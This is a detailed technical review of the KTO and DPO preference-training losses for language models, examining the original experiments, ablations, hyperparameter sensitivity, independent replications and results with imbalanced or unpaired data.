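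KTO grew out of a surprising result in this set-up. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF normally uses, samples new responses, scores them with a reward model, and limits how far each update can move the language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified offline version on the responses already in the data, replacing the reward model's scores with +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every other response. For stability, they kept the reference model fixed and loosened PPO's limits on the ratio between new and old probabilities from the usual 0.8 and 1.2 or so to 0.25 and 4. This version did as well as DPO on every model up to 13 billion parameters, but it fell well behind on the 30-billion-parameter Llama and was sensitive to its settings. The results suggested to them that labeling each response as good or bad might be enough with a better loss function, so they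 designed KTO.

None of the methods Ethayarajh and colleagues tried added much to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two methods will tie if neither has much effect, so the ties on the four smallest models are weak evidence that rewards of +1 and −1 can replace pairs. The ties on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter Llama are better evidence. The researchers took the SFT targets from the same responses they used for preference training, and they expect preference training would have added more if the two sets had differed more.

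After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on all seven models, with no significant difference on any Pythia model. KTO's designers suggest that the choice between the two losses matters only once a model has enough capacity. But the significant differences they report for the Llama models, at 7 and 30 billion parameters, are between models that had skipped SFT.

Despite these ties, either method could still be better. The instructions for Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library behind these experiments, describe sampling 512 responses from a model for GPT-4 to judge. With that many responses per model, the 90% margin of error on the gap between two win rates is about five points, so a comparison of this size would usually fail to detect a true three-point difference. Contextual AI also released 56 of the trained models, covering seven sizes and eight training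 methods, so other researchers can repeat the judging with more prompts.

### Human judges on OpenAssistant

In a separate experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a newer model, on OpenAssistant alone. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's response over the SFT target in 65.2% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 60.0%. The 90% intervals for KTO (61.6–68.8%) and DPO (56.3–63.7%) overlap, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the difference is not significant. Mistral-7B scored 52.5% before this training, and the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 62.1%.

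They then repeated the comparison with people. They drew 256 multi-turn conversations at random from the OpenAssistant test set and sent them to an annotation company, whose workers chose between a model's reply and the SFT target. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model. KTO won 72.9% of them and DPO 62.1%. These intervals also overlap, though only by a fraction of a point, and the gap is significant at the 5% level. (Two 90% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the two results is significant.)

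The human evaluation is the best evidence in the original experiments that people prefer KTO's output, but it covers only one pair of models trained on one dataset. The error bars account only for the choice of test conversations, and retraining with a different random seed could shift either win rate. The workers also never saw a KTO reply next to a DPO reply. They compared each model's replies with the same human-written answers, so the result depends on comparing two separate win rates.

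Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the gap is wider with human judges than with GPT-4, at 10.8 points against 5.2, and explain this by their Theorem 4.2, that fitting preferences is not the same as maximising value. But if the two evaluations are treated as independent, the extra 5.6 points are about one standard error, so chance could easily account for them. GPT-4 was also a rather poor substitute for the human judges, agreeing with them on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones, where random guessing would give 50%.

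It is also unclear whether the Mistral models in this experiment had SFT. The results table labels them Mistral-7B plus DPO and Mistral-7B plus KTO, while the labels for the Pythia and Llama models include SFT. If the Mistral models had no SFT, part of the gap could come from DPO's known difficulty with models that skip that stage, and the gap would be a poor guide to how the methods compare in the usual pipeline.

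### Benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback

The largest differences between KTO and DPO appeared with Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone SFT on the UltraChat dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one copy with DPO and another with KTO, for one pass each through UltraFeedback. They tested both on GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and four other benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, HumanEval contains programming problems, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA contains questions in many languages about a passage that includes the answer.

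| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, no reference point | KTO, concave | KTO, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 6.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.6 | 28.8 |
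| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 29.7 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 8.5 points higher on BBH. GSM8K accounts for about 60% of the difference in their average scores. The differences on MMLU and HumanEval are too small to matter. HumanEval has only 164 problems, according to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction datasets, so KTO's 0.8-point lead there amounts to little more than one problem.

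KTO scored 5.3 points below DPO on TydiQA and also fell below the SFT model. Readers could easily miss this because the TydiQA and AlpacaEval 2 results appear only in an appendix. The lower score may come from style rather than weaker comprehension of the passages. TydiQA's F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, so a friendly full sentence scores lower than a bare name or date, even though a judge of chat responses may well prefer the sentence.

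*How Far Can Camels Go?* reports a similar trade-off. A 13-billion-parameter Llama trained on people's conversations with chatbots scored 70.5% on an earlier version of AlpacaEval but 30.5 on TydiQA. The same model trained on a mixture of human-written datasets scored 35.0% on AlpacaEval and 47.0 on TydiQA. If KTO made Zephyr's answers wordier, that could explain both its loss on TydiQA and some of its gain on AlpacaEval 2, where the reported win rates are not corrected for length. It would not explain the gain on GSM8K, which is scored on the final answer.

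Two of KTO's designers also worked on *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), which applied KTO to two other instruction-tuned models, GritLM 7B and GritLM 8x7B. The paper did not run DPO for comparison, but its results show whether the changes seen on Zephyr recur in other models.

| Model | GSM8K before and after KTO | BBH before and after | TydiQA before and after | AlpacaEval before and after |
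|---|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM 7B | 57.5 → 57.5 | 54.8 → 55.4 | 55.4 → 55.8 | 74.8 → 86.7 |
| GritLM 8x7B | 61.5 → 79.5 | 70.2 → 67.1 | 58.2 → 31.4 | 84.0 → 95.3 |

Only the AlpacaEval score rose in both models. The GSM8K score did not change in the smaller model, which is built on Mistral-7B like Zephyr, but rose by 18 points in the larger one. The smaller model started with a higher score than Zephyr and so had less room to improve, but the larger model started higher still. KTO can evidently produce a large gain in maths, but the 13.5-point lead on Zephyr is not a safe estimate for other models.

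### Where the gain on UltraFeedback comes from

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's design by changing one part of the loss at a time and retraining Zephyr each time. The results of these ablations are in the last three columns of the Zephyr table.

Fixing the reference point $z_0$ at zero, instead of estimating it from the batch, lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. That version still beat DPO by 9.5 and 4.9 points, so the batch estimate accounts for less than half of KTO's lead on each test.

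The concave version replaces each example's loss of $1-\sigma(u)$ with $-\log\sigma(u)$, the function DPO uses, where $u$ is β times the distance from the reference point and is positive on the correct side. This change removes the property described in Proposition 4.1, so examples far on the wrong side of the reference point produce a large gradient instead of almost none. Scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, which eliminated about four fifths of KTO's lead on GSM8K and all of it on BBH.

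The concave version of KTO performs much like DPO, even though it trains on single labels. Its scores are within 2.5 points of DPO's on all six tests, and both KTO's loss on TydiQA and its gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappear. On this dataset, then, breaking up the pairs seems to have had little effect by itself, and KTO's gains and losses come mostly from the shape of its curve. The concave version is also the same as BCO except for its reference point.

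Some of the drop could come from the size of the updates rather than the concave shape of the loss. At the start of training, the concave loss scales gradients by β/2, twice KTO's factor, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. Running the concave version at several learning rates would separate the two explanations.

The risk-neutral version removes the curve, so training pushes every response equally hard, however far it has already moved. The reference point then only shifts the loss by a constant, which has no effect on training. The model's score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell from 52.6 to 6.1, and its GSM8K score fell to 42.0, still slightly above DPO's. It still did comparatively well on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge of chat responses gave it 10.3%, more than DPO's 7.8%.

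These results only partly fit the theory behind KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of human-aware loss functions, or HALOs, which measure a response's reward against a reference point and give further gains no more weight than earlier ones. DPO, KTO and PPO's clipped loss are all HALOs. In the experiment with seven models, the HALOs matched or beat two non-HALO alternatives, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. However, KTO without a reference point, which is not a HALO, did better on GSM8K and BBH than the concave version, which is one, so being a HALO is a poor guide to which variant of KTO will work.

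Ethayarajh and colleagues extend their argument about noisy labels to UltraFeedback, saying that even GPT-4's ratings can be noisy and contradictory. The concave ablation is consistent with this, because it restores the influence of the examples that KTO ignores. But they did not measure how many ratings were wrong, and ignoring hard examples could help for other reasons, such as keeping the model closer to its starting point.

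### Training settings

DPO raised Zephyr's average score by only 0.2 points over SFT, and its BBH score fell. DPO may offer little benefit on this data, or its settings may have been unsuitable. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the learning rate and optimiser from the original DPO experiments and used them for both DPO and KTO. They did not report searching for the best learning rate for either method on Zephyr.

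Using the same learning rate for KTO and DPO doesn't guarantee that either method ran at its best. It may have hurt KTO's results, since KTO's designers recommend a higher rate for it than for DPO. It is unknown whether DPO would have gained more from tuning than KTO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report KTO results on Zephyr for seven combinations of β and the desirable class weight $\lambda_D$, with the undesirable weight fixed at 1. GSM8K scores ranged from 43.0, with $\lambda_D$ at 2, to 54.0, with β at 0.01. BBH scores ranged from 30.5, with $\lambda_D$ at 0.5, to 52.6 at the default. The range on GSM8K is nearly as wide as the gap between KTO and DPO, and the default used for the main comparison was the best of the seven on BBH and the second best on GSM8K. Averaged over all seven, KTO scored 49.5 on GSM8K and 46.6 on BBH, which reduces its lead over DPO's single setting from 13.5 to 9.5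 points on GSM8K and from 8.5 to 2.5 points on BBH.

The average slightly understates KTO's performance because some of the settings were deliberately extreme. All seven settings still beat DPO on GSM8K, so a poor choice of β for KTO would not have reversed that result. A comparable search for DPO could have narrowed the gap.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss function is best in every case. They call KTO the natural choice when feedback is already binary, especially if one class is much larger than the other. For paired data, they consider the choice less clear because it depends on how noisy the labels are.

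## Independent benchmarks on the same preference data

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO at only one setting on Zephyr, so KTO's lead could come from a better loss function or from a badly tuned DPO baseline. Several other groups have since compared the two methods after SFT on the same preference data, splitting the pairs for KTO. They found that DPO usually does better on chat benchmarks. KTO's lead on GSM8K has been reproduced more consistently, though often only because KTO lowered the model's score less than DPO did.

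### Chat scores with both methods tuned

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran the most careful of these comparisons in *SimPO*, which introduces a paired method of the same name. The method drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. DPO and KTO were both baselines, so the researchers had no obvious stake in which of the two did better. Niklas Muennighoff, one of KTO's designers, advised them on training the KTO models.

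The experiments used Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each from two starting points. The SFT settings started from the pretrained model, which was trained on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback's pairs, nearly the same recipe as Zephyr's. The Instruct settings started from the developer's instruction-tuned version and used fresh pairs. To make these pairs, the model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, picked the best and the worst.

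For both DPO and KTO, they tried four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and three values of β, then reported the best result. They left KTO's class weights at 1, which suits pairs split into separate examples. In the table below, "start" means the model before preference training, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | KTO | Arena-Hard: DPO | KTO | GSM8K: start | DPO | KTO |
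|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Mistral, Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3, Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3, Instruct, relabelled | 26.0 | 48.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 66.4 |

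DPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 every time. The two Mistral gaps are only about 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors (treating the two scores as independent), so either could be chance. The gaps on the Llama 3 SFT and Instruct models, at 2.7 and 3.6 standard errors, are much harder to attribute to chance. On Arena-Hard, DPO won in three of the original four settings, and KTO's one win, on Mistral Instruct, is well within the margin of error.

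KTO and DPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO scored 0.3 points lower than DPO on the Mistral SFT model and 0.1 or 0.2 higher in the other three settings. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DPO scored higher in three of the four settings.

Answer length explains little of this. On AlpacaEval 2, KTO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's with the Mistral SFT model and slightly longer in the other three settings, but that benchmark's win rates are adjusted for length. Arena-Hard has no such adjustment, so part of KTO's 4.8-point deficit on the Mistral SFT model may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. On Llama 3 Instruct, however, KTO scored 6.2 points lower than DPO even though its answers were longer.

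The Mistral SFT setting is close enough to the original Zephyr experiment for a direct comparison. Without length correction, both starting models won just over 6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues reached 7.8% with DPO and 12.5% with KTO, while Meng and colleagues reached 12.5% with DPO and 9.1% with KTO, so the two methods' best results tie. DPO's higher score in the second study suggests that the first used poor DPO settings, which were borrowed from another project. But KTO scored lower in the second study, so Meng and colleagues may not have found its best settings either.

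KTO might have done better with a higher learning rate. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) later repeated the DPO run on the Llama 3 SFT model in *Explicit Preference Optimization* and reported a best learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. KTO's designers say that it usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, which here would be $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. The search used the same range for both methods and stopped at $10^{-6}$, so it covered DPO's likely range well but only the bottom of KTO's.

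The sampling temperature for Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2 may also have helped DPO. Meng and colleagues chose it by trying five values with the DPO model, then used the same value for every method. But they generated the Arena-Hard answers without random sampling, and DPO also won there with both Llama 3 models.

They later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct runs with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of PairRM (the last row of the table). DPO's win rate rose by 7.9 points and KTO's by only 1.0, so the gap between them roughly doubled, to 14.1 points. This fits the KTO designers' prediction that DPO would do better on preference data with little noise. Noise may not be the only reason, though. ArmoRM's rankings could be closer to those of the AlpacaEval judge, and a KTO model held back by a low learning rate would also benefit less from better labels.

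### Whether the mathematics gain held up

Three groups found that KTO beats DPO on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, when Mistral-7B is trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. KTO led by 13.5 points in the original experiment and by 16.8 points in a close replication by Meng and colleagues. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, used the same kind of SFT model and the same pairs, and measured 34.7% for KTO, 30.6% for DPO and 26.8% for SFT alone.

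The three studies disagree about how much KTO outperforms DPO, mainly because DPO's results varied so much. Compared with SFT alone, KTO added between 8 and 15 points in all three. DPO added 1 point in the original study and 4 in Saeidi et al., but lowered the score by 6 in Meng et al.

Outside this one recipe, KTO hardly improved math scores. On the Llama 3 SFT model, KTO and DPO both lowered the GSM8K score by more than 7 points, to about the same level. On Llama 3 Instruct, KTO lowered it by 11.7 points and DPO by 18.9. On Mistral Instruct, DPO scored 1.5 points higher than KTO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

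Saeidi and colleagues also trained Mistral Instruct, but on UltraFeedback's original answers instead of the model's own. KTO scored 38.3% and DPO 33.6%. The KTO score is within a point of the one Meng's group obtained from the same starting model, but the DPO score is almost 7 points below theirs. DPO may lose more mathematical ability when other models wrote the answers in the pairs. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

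On Llama 3 Instruct, KTO's results look a lot like those of milder DPO training, with half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 60% of its loss on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues produced the same kind of tradeoff by changing only the learning rate. When they raised it from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ for their own SimPO method on the relabelled data, the length-controlled win rate rose from 38.8% to 53.7%, while the score on a version of GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt fell from 77.9% to 57.4%. The model scored 78.5% on that version before preference training.

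At the lowest learning rate, the model trained with SimPO beat KTO's 34.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and lost almost no mathematical ability. SimPO needs pairs, so a developer who has them and wants to protect a model's mathematical ability could try a lower learning rate before switching to KTO. The trade-off between the two scores doesn't appear in every model. On Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, changing the learning rate made little difference to either score.

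A weaker version of DPO's effect doesn't explain KTO's result on the Mistral SFT model. It would put the score between 21.8% and 28.1%, but KTO reached 38.5%.

Meng and colleagues suggest that paired losses can hurt performance on mathematics by widening the gap between two solutions while making the correct one less likely. This would matter most when the solutions differ by a single digit. KTO should suffer less because its loss goes up whenever a good answer becomes less likely relative to the reference point, whatever happens to the bad one. But the concave version of KTO has the same property, and it lost most of the GSM8K gain in the original ablation. If the explanation were right, KTO should also have had an advantage on the Llama 3 SFT model, but it had practically none.

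A method can preserve math performance without unpaired labels. ORPO, a paired method that adds an SFT term to its loss, scored 42.2% in math starting from the Mistral SFT model and 50.0% starting from the Llama 3 one, higher than KTO in both cases.

Neither method consistently won on the other five academic tests that Meng's group ran. On the Mistral SFT model, KTO beat DPO on all five, including by 2.4 points on MMLU and 3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On Llama 3 Instruct with the original labels, KTO trailed DPO on all five by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

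### A study that ranks KTO first

Saeidi and colleagues compared KTO with three paired methods, DPO, IPO and CPO. They concluded that KTO consistently did best, but their scores after SFT support a weaker claim. KTO beat DPO on eight of twelve academic tests, but its lead was more than about a point only on GSM8K and a test of causal judgement. DPO won on MMLU and three others.

KTO leads DPO by about half a point on average across seven reasoning tests, 68.83 to 68.29. The printed DPO average is 65.64, an arithmetic error that makes the lead look like more than three points. The causal-judgement test accounts for the entire lead, and DPO's average on the other six is slightly higher than KTO's.

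KTO also had the advantage on MT-Bench after SFT. In the experiments on Mistral Instruct, however, KTO and DPO tied at 7.51 and IPO scored 7.60, although KTO is ranked first in the discussion. Differences this small on MT-Bench mean very little.

All four methods scored best on MT-Bench after training on between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, even though the full dataset has about 63,000. Saeidi and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT had already provided most of the improvement. It could also mean that their longer runs trained the model for too many steps. They updated the model after every 8 examples, so DPO made nearly 7,900 updates in one pass through the full dataset. Meng's group used batches of 128 and made roughly 500 updates at similar learning rates.

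If DPO's performance peaked before the end of its full-length run, comparing final scores would favour whichever method deteriorates more slowly. That may well be KTO, because examples far from its reference point change the model only slightly. This would partly reconcile the two studies, but checking it would require scores from several stages of training.

### Results on human preferences

The preference labels in the experiments above all came from models. Studies that train on human comparisons are less favourable to KTO, though they also tuned it less.

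Jung and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 on Anthropic-HH. KTO improved the win rate over SFT by about half as much as DPO did. In the original experiments, the two methods had performed about equally well on a mixture that included Anthropic-HH.

In the same experiments, BCO's classifier loss, with its shift but without the reweighting of prompts, also trained on split pairs. It beat DPO with StableLM on Anthropic-HH and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. KTO's shortfall is therefore more likely to come from the shape of its loss or from its settings than from splitting the pairs. Jung and colleagues ran all the methods at the same learning rate and β. They designed BCO as an alternative to KTO, so they had less reason to look for KTO's best settings.

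Hu and colleagues used KTO as a baseline for EXPO, their own paired method, on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic-HH. They ran KTO at one setting, with β at 0.1, both class weights at 1 and the same learning rate as the other methods. EXPO outperformed KTO. A result like this can show that a new method beats KTO at its default settings, but it is poor evidence of how well KTO performs when tuned.

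The more recent *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests how well preference training carries over to a different kind of text. The researchers used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then applied DPO or KTO using people's comparisons of such summaries. GPT-5-nano then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. On Reddit posts, the DPO model won 89.9% of comparisons and the KTO model 81.1%. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, both win rates fell by about 30 points, to 58.1% for DPO and 51.1% for KTO.

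The two methods were much closer when the researchers trained on SHP's answers to engineering questions. Both won between 60% and 65% of comparisons on new engineering questions, up from about 55% for the pretrained model.

The learning rates make the summarisation result hard to interpret. KTO ran at $8\times10^{-7}$, 12.5 times lower than DPO's $10^{-5}$, although KTO's designers recommend a higher rate. KTO seems to have had almost no effect when SFT had used a mixture of Reddit and news summaries. That model won 61.6% of comparisons on Reddit posts after SFT alone, 87.7% with DPO added and 60.9% with KTO added. But when SFT had used only Reddit, KTO raised the score from 59.6% to 81.1% at the same low rate, so the learning rate cannot fully explain KTO's failure to improve the other model.

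KTO also kept the model's summaries more varied than DPO did. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each news article and measured how much their meanings differed. The model trained only on Reddit data scored 0.46 after SFT, 0.41 after KTO and 0.24 after DPO. This would be an advantage for KTO if it held at a suitable learning rate, but a method that changes a model less will normally preserve more of its variety.

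### Why the results conflict

The learning rate is probably the most important difference between these studies, and it mostly puts KTO at a disadvantage. Saeidi and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues each used a single rate for every method, and the domain-shift study gave KTO a far lower one. Only the search by Meng and colleagues allowed KTO a higher rate than DPO, by a factor of at most 3.3. None of these studies shows how KTO performs across the range of learning rates its designers recommend.

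The reason KTO would need a higher learning rate is less clear. Its gradient starts at half the size of DPO's, but these studies used optimisers from the Adam family, which divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient size and so cancel most of a constant factor of two. The recommendation could still be right for other reasons, such as how little hard examples contribute to KTO's updates. Only a wider search of learning rates could show how much of DPO's lead a higher rate would remove.

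The same nominal batch size means different things for KTO and DPO in Hugging Face's TRL library, which counts single responses for KTO and pairs for DPO. KTO therefore makes twice as many updates in one pass through the data, each based on half as many responses. Saeidi's group, Jung's group and the domain-shift researchers all used this library. The extra updates partly offset a low learning rate, but they don't make up for one that is 12.5 times lower.

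When scores are close, the choice of judge can change which method comes out ahead. On both Llama 3 models, KTO scored higher on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, but DPO scored higher with GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also use judges from the GPT-4 family, so DPO's wins on those two benchmarks aren't fully independent evidence. KTO did best on GSM8K, which doesn't use a judge. DPO may be better at producing answers that GPT-4 rates highly, while somewhat weakening other abilities.

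Researchers also tend to tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals, as KTO's designers did on Zephyr. Meng and colleagues listed 12 combinations of β and target margin to try for SimPO, in addition to the learning rates, but only three values of β each for DPO and KTO. This makes SimPO's lead over DPO and KTO less impressive, but it does not favour either of those two over the other. Their comparison of DPO with KTO therefore deserves more weight than one by KTO's or BCO's designers.

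Software and test procedures add further noise. The three studies that fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat with SFT measured GSM8K scores of 26.8%, 28.1% and 39.0% before any preference training. Meng and colleagues say one possible cause of low scores on such tests is a mismatched chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Such a mismatch could affect one trained model more than another.

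Even a deliberate repeat of an experiment can produce a different score. Hu and colleagues reran DPO from Meng's Llama 3 SFT model with the published settings and measured a length-controlled win rate of 16.7%, compared with 18.2% in the original. They attribute such differences to a changed batch size and updates to AlpacaEval. The 1.5-point gap is three quarters of DPO's lead on the Mistral SFT model, but much smaller than its lead on Llama 3 Instruct.

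These results favour DPO for someone who already has clean preference pairs and wants a better chat model. They support KTO's reputation for matching or beating DPO on paired data only on GSM8K, and mainly with Mistral-7B. Searching KTO learning rates up to $5\times10^{-6}$ could still change the chat result. The table gives margins in percentage points, except for MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale.

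| Study | Model | Preference data | Metric | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, four settings | UltraFeedback, or the model's own answers to its prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | DPO in all four | 2.0 to 7.2 |
| Meng and colleagues | Same four settings | Same | Arena-Hard | DPO in three, KTO in one | DPO by 3.4 to 6.2, KTO by 1.6 |
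| Meng and colleagues | Same four settings | Same | GSM8K | KTO in three, DPO in one | KTO by 0.3 to 16.8, DPO by 1.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own answers, relabelled with ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | DPO | 14.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own answers, relabelled with ArmoRM | GSM8K | KTO | 11.9 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | KTO | 4.1 |
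| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | Average of seven reasoning tests | KTO | 0.5 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | Tie | 0 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | GSM8K | KTO | 4.7 |
| Jung and colleagues | StableLM 2 1.6B and Mistral-7B | Anthropic-HH | Gain in win rate over SFT | DPO | KTO's gain about half of DPO's |
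| Domain-shift study | Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons of Reddit summaries | Win rate on Reddit posts | DPO | 8.8 |
| Domain-shift study | Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons of Reddit summaries | Win rate on news articles | DPO | 7.0 |

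## Experiments that remove data or change the ratio of good to bad examples

People with clean preference pairs have little reason to choose KTO for a chat model. The case for KTO is stronger when pairs are missing or one label is much rarer than the other, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the experiment behind the "90% fewer" claim. That experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that preference training had barely improved in the first place.

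### Discarding 90% of the good examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into desirable and undesirable examples, randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable ones, and trained Llama-7B with KTO on the rest. At the most extreme ratio, one desirable example for every 10 undesirable ones, they set the class weights to $\lambda_D = 13.33$ and $\lambda_U = 1$ to compensate. The resulting model still had a higher win rate than a DPO model trained on all the pairs. They say that discarding undesirable examples instead gave a similar trend.

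The run used only 45% fewer responses than DPO because it kept all the undesirable examples. About 82% of the remaining examples were no longer paired, so KTO is unlikely to depend on seeing both members of each pair.

DPO was easy to match on this model, though. In the same paper, preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the DPO version of Llama-7B lost more than half of its comparisons with the SFT targets. If the run began from an SFT model, KTO could have matched DPO without learning anything from the skewed data. A comparison with the SFT model alone would show whether this happened.

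Ethayarajh and colleagues do not say whether the run began from SFT. If it did not, the DPO baseline was probably even easier to beat, because DPO does significantly worse than KTO on Llama-7B when both skip SFT, even with all the data. The result would then partly reflect DPO's weakness on models without SFT, which is unrelated to label scarcity.

The experiment also lacks a DPO run on the remaining pairs. Each remaining desirable example still had its undesirable partner, so a tenth of the original pairs were intact, and DPO might have done just as well on those. Saeidi and colleagues, for instance, got their best MT-Bench scores from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs out of about 63,000, with both DPO and KTO. If the mixture used for Llama-7B was equally redundant, the 90% result mostly reflects how little of the data either method needed.

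The test is decent evidence that KTO can train on data with a 1:10 skew without performing worse than DPO on a model of this size. It's much weaker evidence that KTO learns more than DPO would from the same skewed dataset. No independent group appears to have repeated the 1:10 test with DPO as the comparison.

### One response per prompt

Another way to remove the pairing is to keep only one response per prompt, sometimes the preferred one and sometimes the rejected one. This leaves no pairs for DPO to use but doesn't deliberately make either label scarce.

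Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant after removing 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the SFT target in 63.1% of comparisons, against 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 3.1-point lead over DPO and the 2.1-point drop from KTO with all the data are both smaller than the 90% margin of error on the difference, which is about 5 points if the two results are independent. These results suggest that KTO did about as well as DPO with far less data, but not that it did better.

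The 72% figure probably overstates how much information was lost. If each prompt had one pair, splitting it would give two examples, and keeping one would remove only half the data. A 72% cut implies about 3.6 examples per prompt on average. OpenAssistant often has several ranked replies to one message. Splitting every possible pair of three replies gives six examples but only three different replies, and the middle reply is labeled good in one example and bad in another. Some of the discarded examples were therefore probably repeats or contradictions.

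The results on UltraFeedback are clearer. Zephyr scored 50.0% on GSM8K after KTO on one response per prompt, compared with 53.5% after KTO on both responses and 40.0% after DPO on the full pairs. One-response KTO also beat DPO on BBH (49.9 to 44.1) and AlpacaEval 2 (11.6% to 7.8%), and scored lower only on MMLU, by 0.2 points. Halving the data lowered KTO's scores by a few points on most tests but raised its TydiQA score from 31.2 to 37.7, so its average barely changed, from 39.9 to 39.7. One pass through half the data also means half as many updates, which may be why the model kept more of its original ability on TydiQA.

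This is the same comparison in which DPO ran at only one setting and KTO's lead proved hard to reproduce outside GSM8K. The drop from 53.5% to 50.0% doesn't depend on DPO's settings, so it is more reliable than KTO's lead over DPO. It suggests that KTO keeps most of its gain on this data when trained on only one response per prompt, although the labels still came from comparisons.

### Training on good examples alone

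Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran KTO on desirable examples alone, the data that SFT would use. With β at 0.01, KTO's average over six benchmarks was 29.6, almost the same as SFT's 29.7. With β at 0.1, it was 31.1. That advantage came entirely from GSM8K, where KTO scored 12.5% and SFT 1.0%. SFT scored a little under two points higher on AlpacaEval 2 at both settings.

The gradients explain the similarity. SFT raises the log-probability of every response with the same strength, however likely the response has already become. KTO's gradient weakens with distance from the reference point, but at β = 0.01 it weakens so slowly that it is close to SFT's gradient multiplied by a constant. At β = 0.1, KTO largely stops training on responses that it has already made much more likely.

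A developer who has only good examples therefore gains little from KTO over ordinary SFT. Training on only bad examples is riskier because it lowers the probability of those responses without showing the model what to write instead, so the probability can shift to something worse. Hugging Face notes in its manual that some users have trained successfully with only one of the two labels, but it advises a conservative learning rate if all the examples are bad.

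### The class-weight rule

The weight of 13.33 in the 90% test comes from a rule about the effective ratio of desirable to undesirable examples,

$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of examples in each class. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping this ratio between 1 and 1.5. An earlier version of their paper put the upper limit at 4/3, and Hugging Face's manual still gives a range of 1:1 to 4:3. With ten times as many bad examples as good, $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 13.33$ give an effective ratio of 4/3.

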